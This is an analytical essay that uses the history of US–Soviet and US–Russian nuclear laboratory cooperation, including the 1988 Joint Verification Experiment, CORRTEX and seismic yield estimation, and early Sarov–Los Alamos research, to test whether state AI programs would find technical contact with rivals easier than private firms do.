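# US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear laboratory cooperation as a model for contact between state AI programs

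## Weapons laboratories, AI developers and the claim to be tested

From 1988 until about 2014, scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories worked directly with their Soviet, and later Russian, counterparts. They measured the force of each other's test explosions, ran physics experiments together and improved the protection of plutonium and uranium at Russian sites. This is usually called lab-to-lab cooperation, meaning direct technical work between scientists at two countries' weapons laboratories, with government permission but little day-to-day government direction. The work depended on American money. Thousands of specialists took part, according to a policy memo by Alla Kassianova of Stanford University for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbors.

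The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence, which both governments treat as a matter of national security, and each has some interest in how carefully the other's developers work. The nuclear record is an imperfect precedent for contact between technical staff under those conditions. The most obvious difference is that governments owned the weapons laboratories, while private firms build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Whether that difference helps or hinders contact depends partly on how government ownership of the laboratories worked, which was more complicated than the phrase suggests.

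### The six laboratories

The US Army set up Los Alamos, in New Mexico, in 1943 to design the first atomic bombs, and it has designed nuclear explosives ever since. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. Sandia, which began as a division of Los Alamos and has sites in both states, engineers the parts around the explosive: fuzes, firing circuits, and the safety devices and locks that stop a weapon from going off by accident or without orders. All three belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, for much of the Cold War, and have belonged to the Department of Energy, also civilian, since 1977.

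The Russian complex is organized similarly. VNIIEF, the institute of experimental physics in Sarov, designed the first Soviet bomb under the physicist Yuli Khariton. VNIITF, the institute of technical physics in Snezhinsk, in the Urals, followed in 1955 as the second design center. VNIIA, the institute of automatics in Moscow, roughly corresponds to Sandia and develops firing systems and other warhead components. Sarov and Snezhinsk were closed cities that Soviet maps left out. The institutes answered to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately uninformative name, and after 1989 to a series of successors ending with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation.

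On the Russian side, the state owned the institutes and employed their staff. In the United States, the federal government owned the land, the buildings and the weapon designs, but contractors ran the laboratories and employed their staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos until 2006 and Livermore until 2007, so a Los Alamos physicist in 1988 was a university employee with a government security clearance. Consortia that include the university have run both laboratories since. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia until 1993, when the defense firm Martin Marietta took over.

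Under American state ownership, the government owned the assets and the secrets, paid for the work and could forbid any part of it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, encountered this power to forbid work when he took a list of possible joint projects to Washington after visiting the Russian institutes in 1992. Hecker told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that the main response was "No way are we going to do all those things." Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official, gave the go-ahead for closer work in 1994. A government could copy this arrangement for AI by owning a model and its secrets and contracting one of today's firms to build and run it.

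### Secrecy, and reasons to talk to a rival

Governments classify information by marking it as secret and limiting it to people who have a clearance and a need to know. The United States has unusually strict rules for nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, without an official having to mark it, and in principle this applies even to work done outside the government. The same law lets the government declassify the information or share some of it with a foreign state under a formal agreement. Soviet practice was at least as strict. The PONARS Eurasia memo says weapons scientists there had spent decades as "invisible observers" of their own fields abroad.

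Most secrets about frontier AI belong to firms rather than governments. A firm that trains an AI model owns its training methods and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Some firms publish their weights, which lets anyone copy the model. A government can restrict where a firm sends its secrets, for instance through export controls, but it cannot ordinarily hand them over because it does not own them.

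Although both governments had much to protect, they let their weapons designers meet partly for the sake of verification, the measurements and inspections by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Diplomats can agree that no test explosion will exceed 150 kilotons of TNT, but somebody then has to measure the explosion, and the other country has to believe the measurement. The people best able to judge a method of measuring are those who design and test weapons, so both countries sent them to the joint experiment of 1988.

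Another reason is that an accident or theft in one country can endanger the other. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Hecker's greatest worry became that nuclear material, or people who knew how to use it, might leave the country, rather than the weapons the Russian government held. Americans could do little about that without help from the Russians in charge of the material.

Contact can also teach a laboratory about its rival. Hecker told Phippen that the Americans had expected to be well ahead in computer modeling because their machines were far better. On the 1992 visit, the Russians showed them three-dimensional calculations of implosions that Hecker found "exquisite", and explained that poor computers had forced them to think harder. An estimate of Russian ability based on hardware alone would have been too low.

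Hecker did not deny the risk that the other side learns things too. Several participants from both countries told Kassianova that secrecy rules were never hard to observe: "We always knew where the boundary was." They valued the work and wanted it to continue, so their testimony deserves some caution. The American exchange with Chinese weapons laboratories ended very differently, amid accusations of espionage from a 1999 congressional inquiry, published as the Cox Report.

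Diplomats classify contacts between rivals by who takes part. Track 1 is talks between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 is talks between experts from outside government only, such as the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from opposing blocs since 1957. Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts, and the officials often attend in a private capacity so they can explore ideas without committing their governments.

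Lab-to-lab cooperation fits none of these exactly. The American participants looked like outside experts because they worked for contractors, but they held clearances, discussed government property and needed permission to go. Kassianova describes a relationship authorized and supervised by governments, with "a modest degree of autonomy" from the bureaucracy in its early years. In practice, it was closer to Track 1 than to an academic conference. An engineer from a private AI company who meets a Chinese counterpart is in a weaker position. Unless officials join in, the meeting is Track 2, and the engineer can make promises only for the company and may not be able to do even that.

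### Who builds frontier AI at the end of 2026

A state AI program is an effort, owned or directed by a government rather than run by a regulated private firm, to build the most capable AI systems. The United States does not appear to have one. The leading American developers are companies, and the federal government deals with them as such. In September 2026 President Trump and six firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a safety accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The firms have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

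The White House body that set the December deadline is called the Super Intelligence Force, after an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a team of four, under Jay Clayton, that coordinates Washington's AI efforts. It does not develop AI, though its name could suggest that it does.

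The nearest thing to an American state AI program is probably the Genesis Mission, which is part of the Department of Energy, the owner of the weapons laboratories. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion by July (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), but the department has relied heavily on private firms for the AI itself. Eleven partners had pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Companies also outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 team awards. The mission is a large public program for applying AI to science,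 and its stated aims do not commit it to building its own frontier model.

The US government could also become an owner by buying shares. Trump told TIME magazine in September that he would not nationalize the frontier developers but might take stakes in them (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July; Anthropic and the administration denied discussing one. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50%. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, attacked this plan partly because it would give the government a motive never to let the companies fail. A 5% stake would not change the firms' status for contact with China, but a 50% stake might if the government used it to direct their work.

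Congress is meanwhile considering bills that would give the government more control over AI developers without taking ownership of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a license before release, which in their view would put the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. That begins to resemble government direction of the work, though the firms would still own the models and decide what to build within the limits.

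In China, companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI produce most of the strongest models, but there are also state-backed institutes. The best known, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, opened in 2020 with the city government's support. It trains large models and publishes research on their safety. Chinese regulators also require security reviews before a company offers a chatbot to the public. An American who wanted a state counterpart in China could therefore find one, but it would not be the maker of the country's leading models.

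A contest between two state programs at the frontier is thus hypothetical, but people in Washington have taken the idea seriously. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the government might run one safely. She notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts, might give the government effective control without formal nationalization, though lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. Her plan includes a team at a national laboratory, possibly Sandia, that would develop ways to verify international AI agreements. The team would be outside the project's secret core so that it could work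 with foreigners more easily.

### The claim and its opposite

The claim to be tested is that state AI programs would find it easier than private firms do to set up technical contact with a rival. The argument for it has four steps.

1. Governments own the secrets of a state program, so they can decide to share some of them. No board or group of shareholders has to agree.
2. Each side has one counterpart. The American and Soviet complexes each contained several laboratories, but one department or ministry stood above them and could speak for them all. A Chinese official who wants to reach American AI developers today has at least half a dozen companies to approach.
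3. Commercial rivalry drops out. Engineers whose employer has no product to sell lose less by comparing methods with outsiders.
4. Technical trust is therefore easier to build. Trust in this sense is fairly narrow: confidence in the other side's measurements, and in its word about what it will do with what it learns.

The opposite claim is that state ownership makes cooperation harder. A government that owns an AI program is likely to treat it as a weapon, classify most of it and regard any contact with a rival as a counterintelligence matter. If there is only one counterpart, a quarrel between the two governments can close the only channel. Firms can publish, hire across borders and start talking without waiting for a treaty. National rivalry may also grow as commercial rivalry shrinks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) guesses, with much uncertainty, that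 merging Western developers into one project would probably intensify the race with China. On this view, the weapons laboratories cooperated because the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted them to, and state ownership had little to do with it.

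## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew 2021) describes this Joint Verification Experiment as the first official collaboration between the two countries' laboratories on verifying a nuclear treaty. Its immediate purpose was to settle a dispute about measurement that had helped delay a treaty for fourteen years.

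### The treaty and the accusation

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It limited the yield (energy released) of underground tests to 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Verification had little to do with the choice of limit. As van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon offered 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the Pentagon would accept nothing lower. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, and 150 interfered least with American weapons plans. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for single explosions used in engineering work such as excavation.

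Both governments said they would respect the limit starting in 1976, but the United States did not ratify either treaty. President Carter set them aside because he wanted a ban on all tests. The Reagan administration opposed such a ban and argued that it could not ratify the existing treaties until it could measure Soviet explosions more accurately. It also repeatedly told Congress that some Soviet tests were "likely" violations. The evidence came mostly from seismometers, which the administration considered too inaccurate to verify the treaty.

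### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake, and stations thousands of kilometers away can record them. Seismologists turn the recordings into a yield in two steps. They start by calculating a magnitude from the P waves, the compression waves that arrive first:

magnitude = log(A / T) + C

Here A is the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometers, T is the duration of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. They average the result over many stations. Then they convert it to a yield W, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

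magnitude = p + q · log W + bias correction

The United States derived the constants p and q from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept the values secret.

The bias correction caused most of the trouble. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits the wave strongly, so the same explosion looks bigger there. American scientists had seen this problem in 1965, when they fired an 80-kiloton device called Longshot under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Comparisons with other types of wave put the gap between Nevada and the Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4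 units of magnitude. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, so ignoring a gap of 0.35 would inflate a Soviet yield by a factor of about 2.7.

In 1977 the scientific panel that reviewed the US Air Force's monitoring agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction. It recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. If the right correction was 0.35 magnitude units, applying half of it would have made a lawful 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 250 kilotons. The government increased the correction several times over the next decade, but the accusations continued. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating on a failure to account properly for the geology.

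Apart from this systematic error, readings also scatter at random. Seismologists express the scatter as a factor. With a factor of 2, 95 out of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. This was the figure that the administration usually quoted, and it assumed that analysts used P waves alone. They could do better by adding surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock below. If n methods have independent errors and each has a factor K, the combined factor is

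F = exp(ln K / √n)

Combining two methods of estimating yield that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Most seismologists thought that combining methods would achieve a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large Soviet tests without help from the Soviet government.

To improve on that, they needed to calibrate the site by recording a few explosions there whose yields they knew by some other means and fitting the formula to them. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration to reduce the factor to 1.3, matching the accuracy of seismic estimates in Nevada. But one calibration shot might not have been enough. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), a Norwegian report on 96 explosions at the Shagan River area of the Soviet site, found that P-wave magnitudes, relative to Lg waves, were about 0.15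 units higher in the southwest of the area than in the northeast, which is enough to change a yield estimate by half.

### Estimating yield from a crushed cable

The administration wanted to measure Soviet tests from a few meters away. Its preferred technique, CORRTEX, dates from the 1970s and works because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the surrounding rock. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) describes the procedure. Engineers drill a satellite hole about 10 meters from the hole that holds the device and slightly deeper, which for a large test means more than 650 meters. They lower an electrical cable into the satellite hole. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it at the crushing point.

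A recorder at the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse reflects off the crushing point, and the time it takes to return gives the length of cable that remains. If the satellite hole is a distance d from the device, and the shock wave has shortened the cable from L₀ to L, Pythagoras's theorem gives the radius of the shock wave at that moment:

R = √(d² + (L₀ − L)²)

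The analyst now has a list of radii and times, and fits them to an equation known as the Los Alamos Formula:

R = a · W^((1−b)/3) · t^b

R is in meters, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. Lamb uses a = 6.29 and b = 0.475, values that the Office of Technology Assessment traces to a 1982 paper by Heusinkveld. The yield enters in this form because explosions in the same rock follow the same curve once distance and time are both divided by the cube root of the yield.

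A small error in the radius produces a much larger error in the yield. With b = 0.475, the exponent of W is 0.175, so calculating W from R means raising R to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7. A radius that is 1% too large gives a yield that is nearly 6% too large. For example, the formula puts the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion 15.1 meters out after one millisecond. An analyst who measured 15 centimeters more than that would report about 159 kilotons. The electronics can locate the crushing point to about 5 centimeters, which is accurate enough. The greater risk is uncertainty about where the two holes run, hundreds of meters down, so engineers survey them with lasers or gyroscopes. Lamb's rule of thumb is that an error of one meter changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

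The formula is also limited in scope. It was fitted to American explosions, almost all of them in Nevada, and works only during a short interval when the type of rock happens to make little difference. For a 150-kiloton test, that interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds. The formula closely reproduced the yield of Piledriver, a 62-kiloton test in granite, but gave about 60% of the true yield for a small explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment. Over the years, different groups had also used constants different enough to change estimates by tens of percent.

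The table below lists the figures each camp quoted for explosions near the limit. The last column gives the range in which 95% of readings should fall if the true yield is 150 kilotons.

| Method | Conditions | Factor | Readings for 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, P waves only | Stations abroad, site not calibrated | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Seismic, several wave types | Stations abroad, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | 94 to 240 (at 1.6) |
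| Seismic, several wave types | Site calibrated | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX | Soviet site, familiar rock | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX | Nevada | 1.15 | 130 to 173 |

Both CORRTEX figures are State Department estimates, and nobody had yet tried the method at a Soviet site. In a statement of August 17, 1988, the White House called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement and the most accurate available (Reagan Library, 1988). Lamb objected to the word "direct" because both methods infer the yield from how the explosion moves rock.

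### From Geneva to the test sites

In the summer of 1986 the two governments agreed to talks on nuclear testing. Soviet negotiators reportedly wanted to discuss a complete ban with seismic verification, and the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX to verify the existing treaties. In April 1987 the Soviet side suggested experiments at both test sites to compare the methods. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva that November, and both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to help the diplomats. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, approved the experiment at their Washington summit in December.

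In January 1988, 20 testing experts from each country visited the other's test site to see how it prepared an explosion. Drilling began in March. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on May 30, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The agreement and its annex ran to 105 single-spaced pages.

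The agreement allowed each country to run sensing cables down the hole that held the device and a satellite hole. Each could also use recordings from its own national seismic network and from five designated seismic stations in each country. To help with the seismic estimates, each government gave the other data in June on five of its past tests, including the yields and the local geology. American negotiators had lacked such calibration data since the 1970s. The original treaty provided for an exchange only after ratification.

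Comparing two methods requires a true value to check them against, which was hard to establish. The Soviet side first proposed that each country supply the device for the explosion at the other's site. The Americans would then have known from their own design roughly what yield to expect in Kazakhstan. Instead, each country exploded its own device at home. The negotiators agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the device's own hole as the true yield, so CORRTEX was judged partly against a version of itself. Countries running a similar experiment for AI would also need to agree on an independent measure.

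### Protecting the design of the device

Analyzing the radioactive debris is the most accurate way to measure a nuclear explosion's yield, with an uncertainty of about 10%. However, the debris also reveals information about the weapon's design and performance, so governments do not usually consider this method for treaties.

CORRTEX was safer, but Lamb identifies three ways it could expose secrets. Visitors would be at the site for about ten weeks and could watch the preparations. They would also need to examine the outside of the canister that held the device, because a long canister can distort the shock wave and spoil the reading. Finally, a sensing cable picks up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed record of that pulse would reveal how the device was designed and how well it worked.

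American engineers built the CORRTEX recorder to avoid collecting sensitive information. It used the arrival of the explosion's electromagnetic pulse to mark the start of the explosion. Lamb notes that the United States could insist on the same restraint in Soviet equipment, and that either side could require metal cages around the recorders to block stray signals. The US government studied the risks in detail and concluded that it could accept Soviet visitors in Nevada. The visits brought people close to the hardware. A photograph from Semipalatinsk in August 1988 shows specialists from both countries beside the Soviet test container before it went down the hole.

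### The results

The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on August 17. Press reports said the designers had expected a yield of about 140 kilotons. The two CORRTEX readings were reportedly about 155 and 163, both over the treaty limit, while American seismic stations gave about 140. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department replied that the explosion had stayed within the limit.

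The readings do not show that the United States broke the treaty or that CORRTEX failed. Even 163 is within a factor of 1.3 of 140, though it is harder to reconcile with the 15% accuracy that the State Department claimed for Nevada. Lamb calculated that, if the true yield was 140 and the claim was right, two such high readings would occur together about once in 300 tries. Yet the negotiators had agreed to count one of those readings as the true yield. The treaty's "whoops" clause, as officials called it, tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, so it would have covered a small overshoot anyway.

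The Semipalatinsk test followed on September 14. That day, before the negotiators had returned to Geneva, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined surface waves with P waves to get a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They argued that this supported earlier conclusions about the size of past Soviet tests and Soviet compliance with the treaty. Their uncertainty factor was 1.28 at the 68% level, or about 1.6 at the usual 95%, so a match that close involved some luck. It is better evidence that the bias correction was about right than that seismology is always so precise.

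More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four seismic estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Outside scientists could have added six more data points, from the September test and the five past tests in the June exchange. But the US government refused to release those yields, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission. A lawsuit to obtain them was dismissed after the Soviet Union broke up. Government control of the data had made the exchange possible, but it also let the US withhold the results from its own seismologists.

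Negotiators then wrote new verification protocols, which President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. These let each country take hydrodynamic measurements of the other's tests above 50 kilotons and record those tests at seismic stations inside the other's territory. The Senate unanimously approved ratification of both treaties on September 25. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on October 24, so the Americans had no later Soviet tests to measure with the hydrodynamic method they had pushed for.

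### Whether the on-site method was necessary

Critics thought that seismology was already good enough. In May 1988, before either test, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method of calculation, and that the same method put a similar number of American tests over the limit. A country that tests up to a limit will produce some estimates above it even if it complies. Even the leader of the treaty verification program at Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, had told the Senate in 1987 that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

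The critics also said that officials had misrepresented the factor of 2. A Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and the chance of two such explosions both being estimated that low is about 1 in 1,600. A cheating government also could not choose the direction of the error, so a secret test of 200 kilotons might just as easily be estimated at 250.

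Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the demand for CORRTEX was a way of delaying a complete test ban. CORRTEX requires a hole beside the device before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test, and negotiating over it brought a ban no closer. They were not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a ban. But they could quote Frank Gaffney, an opponent of test bans who had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in September 1988 that opponents of a ban inside the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues.

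The administration answered that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, set out this position. A Pentagon official added that most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so illegal tests of 300 to 450 kilotons could have real military value. The official also complained that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union. Other officials dismissed the Office of Technology Assessment's study as flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it. The committee's chairman took the unusual step of publishing a rebuke with the transcript.

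The administration's case for using CORRTEX to calibrate seismic monitoring was stronger than its critics tended to allow. Calibration depends on knowing the true yield of a few explosions, and under the 1974 treaty each government had only the other's word for those yields. CORRTEX could check them independently. Both Lamb and the Office of Technology Assessment recommended using it for this purpose and then relying on seismometers. The case for using it on every large test, with foreign staff at the site for weeks each time, seems much weaker.

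### The private seismic stations

Private scientists reached the Soviet test site two years before the government teams. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group that employed Paine, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and its seismologists installed three temporary stations around the site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests and did not resume them until February 1987. The partners calibrated the area with chemical explosions of known size, and a seismometer 255 kilometers away clearly detected one of 10 tons. The Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* records a similar explosion of 10 tons of TNT in Nevada in April 1988.

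The US government had been slower. In 1979 it proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet side accepted within months. By then the US had restricted technology exports over the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it withdrew the offer. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, in effect taking over the NRDC's work. The White House rejected this, even though the Pentagon was complaining that year about the lack of data. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities went ahead with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy, and planned a network of about 20 stations.

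This history suggests that private groups can sometimes arrange technical contact more easily than state programs. The NRDC, a private group with no weapons secrets, needed much less permission from Washington, and it showed that the Soviet authorities would accept American instruments near a test site. Its partner was a Soviet state institution, so the arrangement was private only on the American side. Unlike the weapons laboratories, the NRDC had no nuclear device to explode for comparison and no authority to exchange the yields of past tests. The private and official channels helped each other to some extent, and the Soviet team reportedly used NRDC stations near the Nevada site to record Kearsarge.

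### What the participants valued

Several participants thought the contact between the two sides' scientists mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of the institute in Snezhinsk, recalled that the two teams built trust step by step, and that an American at Semipalatinsk said, "I can't imagine how we could start a war with each other."

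Most of these are recollections by people who went on to support further cooperation, and their memories may have grown more favorable over time. But Lamb, writing between the two tests, reported that participants on both sides already saw the experiment as a joint venture in which they could ask questions, get answers and resolve concerns. The work seems well suited to building such confidence, because each team relied on the other for access and for information about the site's geology and the position of the holes, and could check much of what it was told against its own instruments.

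In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), Hecker of Los Alamos named the experiment as one of two origins of the laboratories' joint work. The directors of the American and Russian design laboratories exchanged visits in February 1992, as described in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Moment Caught on Film Becomes Historic Photo*. By then, some of their specialists had known one another for four years.

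## Joint research and nuclear material security between American and Russian laboratories

The American laboratory directors flew to Sarov on February 23, 1992, to return their Russian counterparts' visit. Soviet scientists had by then been proposing joint research for almost three years, and most of their proposals had gone unanswered.

### Getting permission

In June 1989, Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at Sarov who worked on extremely strong magnetic fields, made the first written offer of joint research. He wrote to Max Fowler, who did similar work at Los Alamos, that it was "high time to think about a joint program". Fowler had followed Pavlovskii's research since 1965 and had first met him in 1982. According to *The VNIIEF/LANL Collaboration* (Lindemuth, Fowler and colleagues, 2002), a history by American and Russian participants, Los Alamos security rules prevented a reply.

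In October 1990 Viktor Mikhailov invited American members of the test ban talks to Sarov, after two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy to clear the visit. The US National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, then demanded a plan for future contacts. Los Alamos supplied one in December, but the council was occupied with the Gulf War, and the laboratory heard nothing for about nine months. In September 1991 a group from Sarov traveled to Moscow to give Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist, a formal proposal for joint fusion research signed by Sarov's director, Vladimir Belugin. Los Alamos never formally replied.

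The US government changed its position when the Soviet Union collapsed. At a retreat on December 16, 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked the American laboratory directors how to keep Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for countries such as Iran and Iraq. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Russian institutes. Watkins replied, "Why don't you?", and his chief of staff asked whether Hecker could go before Christmas. Lindemuth and a colleague, who already had an invitation to Sarov, delivered the American invitations in January 1992. Reinovsky, Schilling and colleagues date formal scientific cooperation from that month.

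The Americans worried mainly that Russian scientists would emigrate. The Russian government was cutting Sarov's funds, but Pavlovskii told his hosts at Los Alamos that Sarov did not want welfare. He and his colleagues expected joint projects to raise their standing with their government. They also said they would rather deal with the Americans alone on sensitive subjects than with a wider group of countries. When Hecker urged them to apply to a new international center that would finance civilian work by former weapons scientists, Belugin dismissed it as nearly worthless, though the Russians later joined.

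The scientists spent a day at Snezhinsk drafting the list that Hecker took back to Washington. It ranged from basic physics to the security of warheads and nuclear material. Hecker heard that National Security Council staff said the document did not exist and threw it in a wastebasket (Hecker 2017). Watkins approved the basic physics almost at once, but everything else had to go through the committees that supervised Nunn–Lugar, the program that paid to dismantle and secure Soviet weapons.

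This is mixed evidence that contact is easier for state programs. One cabinet secretary could open the channel in an evening, but for two and a half years before that, government rules and indifference had kept a willing laboratory from accepting its counterpart's offers, or even answering them properly.

### Why they started with magnetic fields

Pavlovskii and Fowler both used a technique called magnetic flux compression. It begins with a fairly ordinary magnetic field inside a metal tube. Explosives crush the tube inward within microseconds, too fast for much of the field to leak out through the metal. The total magnetic flux therefore stays nearly constant while the area shrinks, and the field grows:

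B = B₀ · (r₀ / r)²

Here B₀ and r₀ are the starting field and radius. Crushing the tube to a tenth of its radius multiplies the field by up to 100, but each shot destroys the equipment. Younger (1993), in *Russian-American Collaborations*, reported that Sarov routinely produced fields of 17 megagauss, or 1,700 tesla. That is more than 500 times the field in a strong hospital scanner, and it exerts an outward pressure of about 11 million atmospheres.

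A related device turns the explosive's energy into a pulse of electric current, a technique physicists call pulsed power. Sarov had generators that delivered 200 megajoules, about the energy in 48 kilograms of TNT, and had run as many as 200 high-energy experiments in a year. Andrei Sakharov had started the work there in 1951, hoping to control fusion. Stephen Younger, who organized the American side of the collaboration, wrote that some Soviet results from 1967 still exceeded anything Western laboratories could do.

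Younger had a program to promote, but earlier evidence also suggests that Americans rated the Soviet work highly. At the US Air Force's request, Los Alamos spent almost $300,000 in 1982 and 1983 copying one of Pavlovskii's generators from his publications. Pavlovskii was in the audience when an American presented the results, and his questions became so awkward that Fowler interrupted to admit the copying. Years later Pavlovskii asked why the Americans had not ordered one from him.

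Each laboratory had also published in the field for decades, so both governments had already decided what the scientists could say. The Soviet scientists had not been allowed to name their institute in their papers, but they had published the physics openly.

The other attraction was Sarov's fusion research. Most fusion research either holds a thin plasma in a magnetic field for a long time or crushes a fuel pellet in billionths of a second. Sarov's approach, called MAGO, fell between these two. Its scientists heated and magnetized a plasma, and planned to crush it with a metal shell driven by one of their generators. The magnetic field slows the loss of heat, so the plasma can be crushed more slowly than a pellet. American analysts had mostly discounted the idea when a Soviet paper described it in 1979. Lindemuth's group re-examined the paper in 1988 and found the approach more than plausible,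 although nobody in the American fusion program was trying it.

Controlled fusion let weapons designers use their skills on an unclassified problem, but fusion research was not completely separate from weapons work. Lindemuth and colleagues acknowledge that weapons laboratories study fusion partly to find out whether a bomb without a fission trigger is possible, and that fusion experiments can help maintain a stockpile. Proposed topics therefore had to be screened. When Pavlovskii handed Younger a list of possible topics in May 1992 and asked for comments by morning, Younger crossed out large sections as sensitive or classified.

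### Contracts and the first joint experiment

Younger's team went to Sarov in June 1992 to choose specific projects. Belugin opened the meeting by complaining that Americans made promises and delivered nothing. He warned that this visit would be their last unless it produced something, and walked out. By Friday the two teams had chosen six topics and agreed to run experiments on two of them within the next fiscal year.

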